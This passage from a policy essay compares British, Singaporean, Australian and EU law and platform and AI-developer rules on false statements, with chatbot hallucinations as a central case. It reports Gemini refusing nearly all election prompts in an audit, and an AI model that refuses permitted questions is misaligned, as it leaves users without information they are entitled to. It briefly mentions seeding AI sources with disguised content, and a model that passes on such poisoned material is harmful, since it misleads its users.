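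Ofcom treats a repost as new content and tells companies to consider the state of mind of the person reposting it. The platform duties were not yet in force at the time of the Southport attack. If they had been, a platform could have had a duty to remove the false name when its inventor posted it, but not when someone who believed it posted the same words. The believers' copies would usually do most of the damage, because there are more of them. Proof from other users that the claim is false might help a little. If a poster repeats the claim after being shown that proof, the platform has better grounds to infer that he knows it is false, but not that he wants to hurt anyone.

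The Act also requires less of platforms on false communications than on terrorism, fraud or foreign interference. Those are "priority" offences, which platforms must assess and guard against in advance. The section 179 offence is not a priority offence, so a platform mainly has to act when someone alerts it to a post.

### Where chatbots fit in British law

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) sets out how the Online Safety Act applies to AI. If a user shares AI-generated text on a social network, the law treats it the same way as text the user wrote. An AI tool that searches more than one website or database counts as a search service. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patients' forums.

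Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the conditions under which a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act: users interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Searching the web generally makes a chatbot more reliable on obscure facts, but it also brings the chatbot under the Act, while one that answers medical questions without searching can remain outside it.

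Honest errors escape whether or not a social network has a duty to act on a chatbot's text. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that text from a company's own chatbot isn't "user-generated", in which case the network has no such duty. Even if the network has a duty, it applies only where there is an offence, and as Ofcom observes, bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". Section 192 therefore considers the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. That works well for a propagandist running a thousand fake accounts, who knows and intends what they post. But when a chatbot invents a claim that nobody at the company has seen, the person who controls it has no relevant knowledge and no wish to hurt anyone, so there is no offence.

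British politicians have spent the past year discussing the gap that Ofcom described. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister's answer that the government would further consider the role of chatbots. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (March 2026) called the Act's application to AI "uneven" and proposed letting ministers extend it by regulation. The House of Lords wanted to go further. On 18 March, peers voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred to widen Ofcom's remit, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

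Ministers got the power they had asked for in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* summarises. They are consulting on how to use it from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives Grok as an example of the problem, because Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images that Grok had created but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Companies brought under the Act could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

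None of this is likely to help someone whom a chatbot misinforms by mistake. The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit priority offences, and the government's examples are child sexual abuse material, intimate images and encouragement of suicide. The provider of a standalone chatbot, which now has no duties under the Act, would gain some, but they would not cover mistakes such as a wrong voting deadline. To cover such mistakes, Parliament would have to define a kind of harmful output without reference to anyone's state of mind.

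### Singapore's two tiers

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, usually called POFMA, took effect on 2 October that year. It has two tiers, the first consisting mostly of orders and the second of crimes.

A minister can have a correction order issued when someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers an order to be in the public interest. Section 11(4), reproduced on the legal site LawPlayer, allows an order against a person who "does not know or has no reason to believe" that the statement is false. The recipient must publish a notice with the government's correction, but the original statement can stay up beside it. The order can also cover "substantially similar" statements or require a notice in a newspaper. Other orders can require someone to stop communicating a statement or require a platform to block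 it.

Under the first tier, publishing a false statement is therefore not a crime, but an individual who refuses to publish the correction risks a fine of S$20,000, a year in prison or both. This resembles the notice rule in the defamation cases, except that the government decides whether the complaint is right.

The second tier applies to people who know, or have reason to believe, that a statement is false and likely to damage one of several public interests, such as security, public health or the outcome of an election. The Global Legal Post's *Facebook adds 'correction' to post under Singapore fake news law* lists maximum penalties of S$50,000 and five years in prison for individuals and S$500,000 for companies, with heavier penalties for falsehoods spread through bots or fake accounts.

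This tier also covers more conduct than section 179. "Reason to believe" can cover a person who ignored obvious warning signs without knowing the truth, and likely harm is enough even if the speaker intended none. If a campaign had read the persuasion research but never checked its chatbot's statistics, and those statistics were likely to influence an election, it would face some legal risk in Singapore but none under section 179.

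In November 2019 Singapore's government issued a correction order to the *States Times Review*, a news site critical of the government. Its editor, who lived in Australia, refused to comply, so the government turned to Facebook, which attached a notice to the post. In January 2020 a forum post falsely claimed that a man in Singapore had died of the new coronavirus, and the government ordered the forum's operator to show users a correction. The second case was close to ideal for the law because the claim was frightening and easy to check, and whoever posted it may well have believed it.

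An order that month against Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian human rights group, is harder to defend. The group had alleged that Singapore's prison officers used a brutal method of execution when a hanging went wrong. The ministry that denied the allegation was also responsible for the prisons. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Correction Direction regarding allegedly published falsehoods by Lawyers for Liberty*, the order was meant to let readers see both versions and draw their own conclusions. The group refused to comply, and the government had its website blocked in Singapore, which left readers with one version.

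### Can the courts correct the minister?

A recipient who wants to challenge an order must first ask the minister to cancel it, and can then go to the High Court. The court can set the order aside if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or isn't a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. Those grounds do not include whether the order served the public interest. The recipient normally has to publish the correction while challenging the order.

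The opposition Singapore Democratic Party challenged orders it had received in December 2019 over its claims about the employment of Singaporeans. *The Online Citizen*, a news site, challenged an order about executions. Two High Court judges disagreed about which side bore the burden of proof. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on both cases. It upheld the Act as constitutional, placed the burden on the person contesting the order, and set aside part of one order against the Singapore Democratic Party.

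So the courts do scrutinise these orders, and a minister can lose. But the party waited nearly two years for a final ruling, long after political debate had turned to other subjects. The burden of proof also matters, because when a minister and a small news site disagree about what happens inside a prison, the minister has the records.

In October 2024 Singapore's parliament passed a separate ban on realistic AI-generated or manipulated depictions of candidates in online election advertising during campaigns. The ban covers fabricated footage, which someone has to choose to publish, and leaves a chatbot's factual mistakes to POFMA.

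### Both tests in one Australian bill

Australia's bill began as a draft in 2023 and reached parliament in September 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024) targets content that is "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. HSF Kramer's *Combatting misinformation and disinformation in Australia* (2024) notes that the words "reasonably verifiable" were missing from the 2023 draft, which had also exempted content authorised by the government.

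The drafters used intent only to distinguish disinformation from misinformation. All such content was misinformation, and it became disinformation if there were grounds to suspect that the person spreading it meant to deceive, or if the accounts behind it were inauthentic. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the distinction usually depends on intent. But the main duties would have applied to both. Platforms would have had to assess the risks from falsehoods and publish their policies on them. This system was closer to the EU's risk duties than to Singapore's orders about particular posts.

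The government therefore sought much less control over individual speech than Singapore has. Canberra Daily's *How the federal government's misinformation bill might impede freedom of speech* explains that the regulator's standards could not have made platforms remove content or ban users, except where bots were behaving inauthentically. The bill imposed no penalty on people who posted falsehoods.

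Critics still thought the Australian bill went too far. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill 2024* welcomed a tighter definition of serious harm but said the threshold was too low and the bill did not protect free expression enough. Fraser and Murphy (2024), in *Bills Digest No. 14, 2024-25*, a parliamentary research paper, could not tell whether the bill would be compatible with Australia's human rights obligations. ANU Law's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2025), a submission from legal academics, expressed doubt that the state should correct speech at all. Its first detailed objection concerned what is reasonably verifiable.

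The academics had picked the right phrase to worry about, though "misleading" seems to me the bigger problem than "false".

People can usually check records to find out whether a claim is false, but whether a true claim is misleading depends on what readers take from it, and people with different politics will often disagree about that. The *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died after his vaccination was accurate, but someone could still have called an ordinary user's post about it misleading. The bill's exemption for professional news would have protected the newspaper.

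The bill finally failed because it lacked the votes to pass the Senate. The conservative opposition called it censorship, while the Greens objected that it exempted media moguls and left technology companies to decide what was true. Maher and Qayyum (2024), in *True or False?*, quote the communications minister's announcement of 24 November 2024 that there was "no pathway" through the Senate and that the government would not proceed. The bill's failure doesn't prove that a verifiability test is unworkable, since some opponents wanted a stronger law and Australia never tried this one.

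### One chatbot error under three laws

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a parent that health officials have withdrawn the measles vaccine because it is dangerous. Nobody at the company that runs the chatbot knows it gave this answer. The parent believes the claim and posts it as a warning. An activist who knows the claim is false then shares the post, hoping to terrify other parents.

| | Section 179 in Britain | POFMA in Singapore | Australia's withdrawn bill |
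|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer | No offence, because nobody knew it was false | Correction order possible if the company "communicated" the answer | Misinformation if the service was covered and serious harm was likely |
| The parent's post | No offence | Correction order; a crime only if the parent had reason to believe it was false | Misinformation if serious harm was likely; no penalty for the parent |
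| The activist's post | An offence if the activist intended non-trivial harm | Correction order and possible prosecution | Disinformation if serious harm was likely; no penalty for the activist |

The first entry for Singapore is uncertain. Under section 11(5), a company does not communicate a statement merely by providing an internet intermediary service, which the Act describes in terms of material from third parties. That description fits a search engine that lists someone else's page, but it fits a chatbot badly because the chatbot composes its own sentences, which is much the same reason that Section 230 probably doesn't protect chatbots in the United States. If a Singapore court agreed that section 11(5) doesn't cover chatbots, the company could receive an order for an answer that only one parent had seen, because the Act has no minimum audience.

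A correction order is also an awkward remedy for a chatbot. On Facebook, the notice goes next to the post, but a chatbot may word the claim differently for the next parent, or not make it at all. The power to cover "substantially similar" statements helps with rewording, but it wouldn't cover a new false claim about the mumps vaccine.

### Is a correction milder than punishment?

Defenders of Singapore's approach can argue that it burdens an honest person very little. The parent keeps the post, pays nothing and gets no criminal record, and other parents learn that the vaccine is still available. Under British law, nothing happens to the parent, but readers get no correction. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it ordered Google to stop a false claim without asking whether anyone was at fault.

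That is a good argument about the remedy, but critics of POFMA object mainly to who applies it. A British prosecutor must persuade a court before anything happens to the speaker. In Singapore a minister can order the speaker to publish the government's view before any court has ruled, and one recognised public interest is preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. A mild power can discourage critics more than a harsh one if it is easier to use. Several of the early orders went to opposition politicians and critical news sites, which fits this concern.

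Correction orders could be designed to address this objection. An independent body could decide whether a claim is false, and the government could have to prove that it is if the speaker objects. The law could also cover only claims that public records can prove or disprove, such as whether a vaccine is available or when voting ends. It would then exclude claims about what officers do inside a prison, because the government controls the evidence.

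With those limits, correction orders suit chatbot companies better than individuals. Forcing the parent to publish a statement she disagrees with intrudes on her freedom. A company whose chatbot made a mistake about a vaccine usually has no opposing opinion, and it can correct the answer for everyone who asks later.

A Facebook user can read a post alongside the government's correction notice and decide which to believe. But if an AI company complies with an order by quietly changing its chatbot's answers, users see only the official version and don't know that anyone disputed it. Any law that allows such orders against AI companies should therefore require that each order be published with the original claim and the evidence against it.

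## The European Union's duties to assess risk and keep data accurate

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Unlike correction orders and criminal charges, which respond to a particular false statement, these duties require companies to look for and reduce dangers in how their services work, even if no one has complained. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties.

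A company's size matters much less under the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. The AI Act adds labelling rules and duties for developers of large models. The main duties in these laws apply whether or not anyone intends to deceive, but none of the laws includes a general requirement that AI output be true.

### Which risks count

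Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large services to assess the systemic risks that come from their design, functioning or use. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is.

The act lists four groups of systemic risk, and a false AI answer could contribute to any of them. CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, points out that the act never defines "systemic risk".

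| Risks listed in Article 34 | A false answer that could contribute |
|---|---|
| The spread of illegal content | An accusation that breaks a country's defamation law |
| Harm to fundamental rights, including privacy and data protection | An invented criminal record for a private person |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security | A wrong voting deadline |
| Harm to public health, minors or people's well-being, and gender-based violence | Advice to cancer patients to avoid the food they need |

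Only the first group requires the content to be illegal. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Articles 34 and 35 don't mention disinformation. It appears only in the recitals, as an example of what companies should consider. Under Recital 84, companies should look at lawful content that contributes to the listed risks, including misleading content. The consensus that disinformation is a central systemic risk came more from years of discussion among experts and officials than from the wording of the law.

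The second paragraph of Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, does mention intent. It requires companies also to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service", for example through fake accounts or automation, affects the risks. A search company would therefore have to check whether propagandists are filling data voids to influence its AI summaries. Even if it found none, it would still have to deal with errors in the summaries, because those come from the "functioning" of the service.

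### What reducing a risk involves

Under Article 35, companies must respond with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They can change a product's design, test its algorithms, moderate content differently or give users more information. They must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights. The article lists prominent marks on realistic fake images, audio and video as a possible measure, but has no equivalent for false text.

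The Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 are more specific about AI. They recommend that generative AI features base election answers on official sources where possible, warn users that answers may contain errors, and direct users to the electoral authorities. Grok later began linking to Vote.gov after giving wrong ballot deadlines, which is close to what the guidelines recommend. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignores them may have to explain how its own measures are equally effective.

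Two recent cases suggest how the Commission would judge a company whose AI makes mistakes. In the first, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated imitations of public figures. The scammers meant to deceive, but the case against Meta doesn't depend on what Meta intended. The Commission says Meta did not properly assess how severe and likely the risk was, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports.

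The second case involves no deception. In November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of letting its recommendation algorithm draw users into long runs of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own reports but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

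Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The same reasoning would apply to a search company that mentioned hallucinations in every report but never measured how often they misled people about voting or medicine. It would apply poorly to a company that had measured the problem and tried sensible remedies but still produced some false answers.

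The act does little for an individual victim because one invented accusation against a solar installer is not a society-wide risk. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act, but they would have to show that a better risk assessment would have prevented the answer that harmed them.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Companies can also use a voluntary code to show that they are reducing the risks. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recognised it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The change took effect on 1 July 2025, and independent auditors now check whether very large services keep the commitments they have signed.

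Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were among the signatories when the code gained this status. X, then called Twitter, had left in May 2023. Companies can also sign some commitments and refuse others. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. Leaving the code does not breach the act, but the recitals allow the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to participate when it decides whether a company has met its duties.

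Most of the code concerns people who deceive. Signatories promise to cut off advertising money for disinformation, make political advertising transparent, and act against fake accounts, bot networks and malicious deepfakes. The 2018 version explicitly excluded errors in reporting. The 2022 version also covers misinformation that people share without meaning harm, and its signatories promise to design their services so that such misinformation is less likely to go viral.

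Even that promise deals with how falsehoods spread between users. The commitment on AI covers transparency and manipulative uses, and sets no standard for how often a chatbot may be wrong. A company could keep every commitment in the code while its chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong polling date. Compliance with the code is therefore good evidence that a platform is dealing with disinformation, but not that its AI is accurate.

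### What the Commission has done about chatbots

The Commission first asked about hallucinations in early 2024, when, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it sent eight large services, including Google Search, Bing and X, questions about generative AI and the risk of false information. Microsoft's reply about Bing left out some internal documents. In May the Commission demanded them in a legally binding request, on the suspicion that Bing may have breached the act. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* lists the suspected risks as hallucinations, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The Commission had announced no finding against Bing on these points by December 2026.

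That request treated honest error and deliberate manipulation as parts of the same problem. The Commission's investigation of Grok, opened on 26 January 2026, is narrower. It covers illegal content such as sexualised images of real people, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission did not list false statements, although by then Grok had misinformed American voters and a court in Hamburg had ruled against its false claim about Campact's funding.

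The Grok case should settle whether a platform can leave its own chatbot out of its risk assessment, so it could still matter for false answers. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual reports without assessing Grok. She argues that X had to assess it, either as part of X or as a "related system". Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that X's latest report discusses AI-generated intimate images, but mostly as something people make elsewhere. The investigation was still open in early December. If the Commission adopts Vergnolle's reading, X will have to examine Grok's errors about elections and health as well as its images.

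The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. The extra duties that come with designation apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so OpenAI was not yet subject to them in December.

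It is unclear how much of ChatGPT those duties will cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. (She adds that being labelled a platform would have brought a liability shield.) Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and that, even if it covers only search, the chat function may count as a related system.

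If the duties covered only search, OpenAI could leave some of its worst errors out of the assessment. ChatGPT invented the embezzlement claim against Mark Walters, for example, without opening any web page. Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument looks strong where the same model writes answers both with and without search, because it would be odd to study only the mistakes it makes after searching.

Google's AI Overviews are easier to classify because they appear inside Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Google must therefore already assess their risks. But the Commission has not yet issued a ruling under the act about a false statement by any AI system.

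### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In the story, he had also tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was close to the real one.

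Defamation law would probably not help him, because it generally requires that the statement reached someone other than the victim. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, a non-EU country, has no such requirement. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint for Holmen with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also wanted a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

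OpenAI had already replied to Holmen with what noyb calls a "template-answer". After the complaint became public, the company said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had since gained web search. noyb accepts that search makes the error less likely to recur, but objects that the original conversation still exists.

noyb's legal argument has a weakness that also sank Walters. It infers from the false answer that OpenAI failed to take every reasonable step, but doesn't identify a step that OpenAI should have taken. It also reads the company's warning that output may not reflect real people as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the law. That goes too far, because a duty to take reasonable steps is not a guarantee that no error will occur.

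The GDPR puts noyb in a better position than Walters, however, because it requires OpenAI to show that it complies. OpenAI would have to explain why ChatGPT answered a question about an unknown man with a murder story when it could have replied that it had no information about him.

In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small note that all of it may be untrue. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, European data protection authorities similarly thought that telling users about unreliable output was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, partly because people are likely to take what ChatGPT writes about individuals as fact.

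The remedy is harder because the model composed the story from probabilities and may contain no stored sentence calling Holmen a murderer that could be corrected. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports an earlier case in which a public figure complained after ChatGPT repeatedly got his birthday wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data, saying correction was not possible. Fine-tuning the model to stop one false story about Holmen might also not prevent it from generating another.

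But a company can control an answer without editing every number in the model. ChatGPT could search before it answers questions about private people, or decline to answer when it finds nothing. These steps would be reasonable and would protect people who have never complained, while an order limited to Holmen's name would protect only him.

Regulators may take a long time to decide any of this. noyb filed one complaint in Norway partly because it considered OpenAI's Irish office a formality and distrusted the Irish regulator, which it accuses of inaction. By 30 June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead on that complaint anyway, according to noyb's case log. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the birthday complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, also went to Ireland. Neither complaint had produced a published decision by December 2026.

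The accuracy principle is the closest thing in EU law to a general duty not to state falsehoods, and it applies even when a falsehood is unintentional or reaches few people. But it covers only information about identifiable people. Wolf River Electric could not rely on it, because the GDPR does not protect companies' data. Nor could a voter whom a chatbot had given the wrong deadline, because a deadline is not information about a person.

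### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly governs how companies build and present AI systems. Its transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Generated content must carry a mark that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

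These rules would have covered the imitation of Biden's voice, but they don't make an answer correct. They require a deepfake to be labelled even if it is accurate, and they allow a falsehood that is clearly labelled. Labels are also easier to count than errors. Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but this figure doesn't show how many were misleading.

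Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate set of duties to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, defines systemic risk, and it ties the definition to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks that signatories must always examine, which include harmful manipulation but not ordinary factual error.

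The act also bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. The ban applies if distorting people's behaviour is the technique's "objective" or its "effect", so a company can violate it without intending that result. But the technique itself must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and an isolated hallucination would be hard to describe as a technique.

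The act imposes a true accuracy requirement only on systems it classes as high-risk. These must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their makers must state that level. Most general chatbots are outside this class, but it includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The campaign chatbot that invents statistics while trying to persuade voters would therefore face an accuracy standard, even if everyone on the campaign believed the statistics. The standard depends on the system's purpose, so no one has to prove intent to deceive.

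That requirement is not yet in force. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest and gave existing generators a few more months to add machine-readable marks. They also banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, effective the first week of December 2026, but did not add a duty of truth.

### Vague duties and the risk of over-removal

Critics of the Digital Services Act complain that companies can't tell what its risk duties require. The annual reports give this some support. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the first two rounds and finds no substantive progress in how companies understand risks to elections and civic debate. The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to help by publishing an overview of the main risks and remedies. *Identifying and assessing systemic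 risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the Board's first overview largely a descriptive compilation, with no clear link between its statements and its sources.

Vagueness can also lead companies to remove too much. A company that risks a fine of 6% of turnover for doing too little about "civic discourse" may find it safest to hide lawful posts that might cause trouble. In 2025 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee accused the EU of using the act to pressure companies into censoring political speech. The danger is greatest with true content. An assessment based only on effects could count the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate story about the doctor who died after his vaccination as a risk to public health.

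The Commission replies that nothing in the act requires companies to remove lawful content, and that they must protect free expression when they choose their measures. The Commission is right about the law, and a platform could add context to the *Tribune* story without hiding it. But a cautious company may still hide or remove lawful content.

Clearer rules might make the free speech problem worse. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that the Commission should not set substantive standards for content, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly. The article proposes instead that civil society develop the standards over time, within a procedure that the Commission oversees. That approach seems wise for contested political claims but is less necessary for voting dates, where the Commission could require a company to publish its error rate without taking a political side.

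Outside researchers could help check those rates. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already requesting such data on Google's AI Overviews. These requests could give auditors the random sample of real searches that Oumi's test lacked.

With chatbots, over-removal usually means refusing to answer. Gemini refused nearly all the election prompts in the European audit, though nobody has shown that the act caused this. The act's usual protections don't fit this problem well, because they entitle users to an explanation and an appeal when a post is removed, and a voter whose question goes unanswered has had no post removed. Companies should therefore count excessive refusals as a risk in their own assessments. Article 34 already allows this, because the rights it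 lists include the freedom to receive information.

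## Platform and developer rules

European law requires very large services to reduce risks but mostly lets them choose what to remove, label or refuse. Companies elsewhere usually have even more freedom, so their own rules largely determine what happens to a false statement. Big social media platforms judge most posts by the harm they could do. AI developers mainly forbid users to deceive people, and deal with their models' own mistakes separately.

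### How four platforms treat sincere falsehoods

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no general ban on falsehood because, as its *Misinformation* policy explains, a ban would be "unenforceable, as we don't have perfect access to information". Meta does remove false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting, whether or not the person posting believes them. Examples include the claim that vaccines cause autism and a wrong date for an election. It also removes some rumours that nobody can verify, if its expert partners think they could lead to violence. A policy of removing only claims proven false would leave those rumours up until someone disproved them, which could be too late to prevent violence.

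TikTok is the most explicit about intent. Its *Combating harmful misinformation* explains that the rules cover both deliberate lies and honest mistakes because "the content's harm is the same either way". The rules exclude simple inaccuracies and falsehoods that damage only a reputation or a business, so repeating the invented lawsuit against Wolf River Electric would not break them. TikTok's new guidelines took effect in September 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition*, a page from an automated tracker, lists substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

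Platforms that ignore intent can end up penalising people who are correcting misinformation. TikTok penalised a video that the charity Full Fact had made to expose misinformation, and rejected the charity's appeal. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, TikTok later reinstated the video and blamed a moderation error. A moderator who considers why someone is repeating a claim is less likely to make that error. YouTube makes exceptions for videos that repeat a falsehood in order to condemn or satirise it.

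YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* prohibit content "aiming to mislead voters" about when or where to vote. One of the examples is simply telling viewers an incorrect voting date, although the quoted wording sounds like an intent test. YouTube also bans false claims that could discourage people from voting, whatever the speaker's aim. In June 2023, however, it stopped removing false claims of fraud in past American presidential elections. MakeUseOf's *YouTube No Longer Removing Videos Spreading Election Misinformation* quotes YouTube's explanation that removal could end up "curtailing political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk" of violence.

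The written rules are only a partial guide to what YouTube removes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube allegedly allows more harmful misinformation amid internal policy shift* describes training materials seen by The New York Times. Since December 2024, these materials have told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest even if up to half their content breaks the rules, compared with a quarter previously.

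X does the least about false text. Its *Authenticity* (2025) policy covers fabricated, altered or misleadingly presented media that could cause serious harm or widespread confusion, and X may do nothing if it can't reliably tell whether the media is misleading. Its *Civic Integrity* (2025) policy covers text, but only about elections and similar processes. If a user reports a post with a wrong polling date, X treats the report as a request for other users to write a note. X restricts a post's reach only in "critical escalations".

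X used to have a broader policy. Its *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, filed with the state's attorney general, says that its definition of "misinformation" came from a help page that X had withdrawn along with its policy on misinformation in crises.

EU DisinfoLab (2023), a non-profit that studies disinformation, found that platforms' AI rules mostly addressed images and video and often overlooked text. Labelling rules still largely overlook text. Meta applies its rules to all content, including text from a chatbot, but requires users to disclose AI use only for realistic video and audio, so someone can paste a criminal record invented by a chatbot into a Facebook post without labelling it.

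### What AI developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid using its products to "manipulate or deceive people", and list fraud, impersonation and election interference as examples. They also ban political campaigning, which OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This ban depends on the scale of the messaging and applies even to accurate messages. A campaign that used OpenAI's models to run a persuasive chatbot would break the rule whether or not anyone knew that the chatbot's statistics were invented.

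Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans misleading claims about democratic processes and harmful health practices only when someone makes them "in order to deceive". The rule's heading refers to misinformation, although the rule covers only disinformation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans spreading false or misleading information about medicine, health or science. The ban appears under a heading about disinformation but doesn't mention the user's motive. On a literal reading, someone who asks Claude about a drug, gets a wrong answer and posts it in good faith has broken Anthropic's rules, while Anthropic broke no rule of its own by supplying the answer. Anthropic is unlikely to punish such a person, but the wording puts the duty on the user, who is less able than Anthropic to prevent the mistake.

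The same policy is unusually direct about the tactic that researchers suspect the Pravda network of using. It prohibits manipulating the sources that AI systems draw on by "seeding them with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". However, Anthropic can enforce this rule only against its own users, and a network that copies Russian state media in bulk has little need to use a chatbot.

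The table compares how the seven companies would treat someone who sincerely spreads a wrong voting date.

| Company | Words from its rules | What triggers action | A sincere mistake about a voting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "risk of imminent physical harm" | Falsity and likely harm; hidden identity under a separate rule | Removed |
| YouTube | "serious risk of egregious harm" | Falsity or manipulation, and grave harm | Probably removed, despite the words "aiming to mislead" |
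| TikTok | "regardless of the poster's intent" | Falsity and significant harm | Covered |
| X | "verifiably false or misleading information" | Provable falsity about voting; deceptive media; coordination | Covered, but usually left to user notes |
| OpenAI | "manipulate or deceive people" | Deception; scale, for campaign messages | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic | "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" | Falsity, deception or coordination, depending on the rule | Covered as worded |
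| Google (AI products) | "in order to deceive" | Deception | Not covered |

Google therefore applies a stricter intent test to users of its AI than to people who post on YouTube, which it owns. This has some logic, because YouTube can remove a video without accusing anyone of lying. An AI company's main sanction is to cut off the user, which is harsh for an honest mistake.

### Why platforms began to judge conduct

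After Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook around the 2016 election, the company had to decide what rule they had broken, since many of their posts were opinions and some were true. It settled on a rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while hiding who runs them. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reported that the company had removed more than 50 such networks in a year. By December 2022 the total since 2017 was over 200, according to *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics on websites* (Peterson, 2022).

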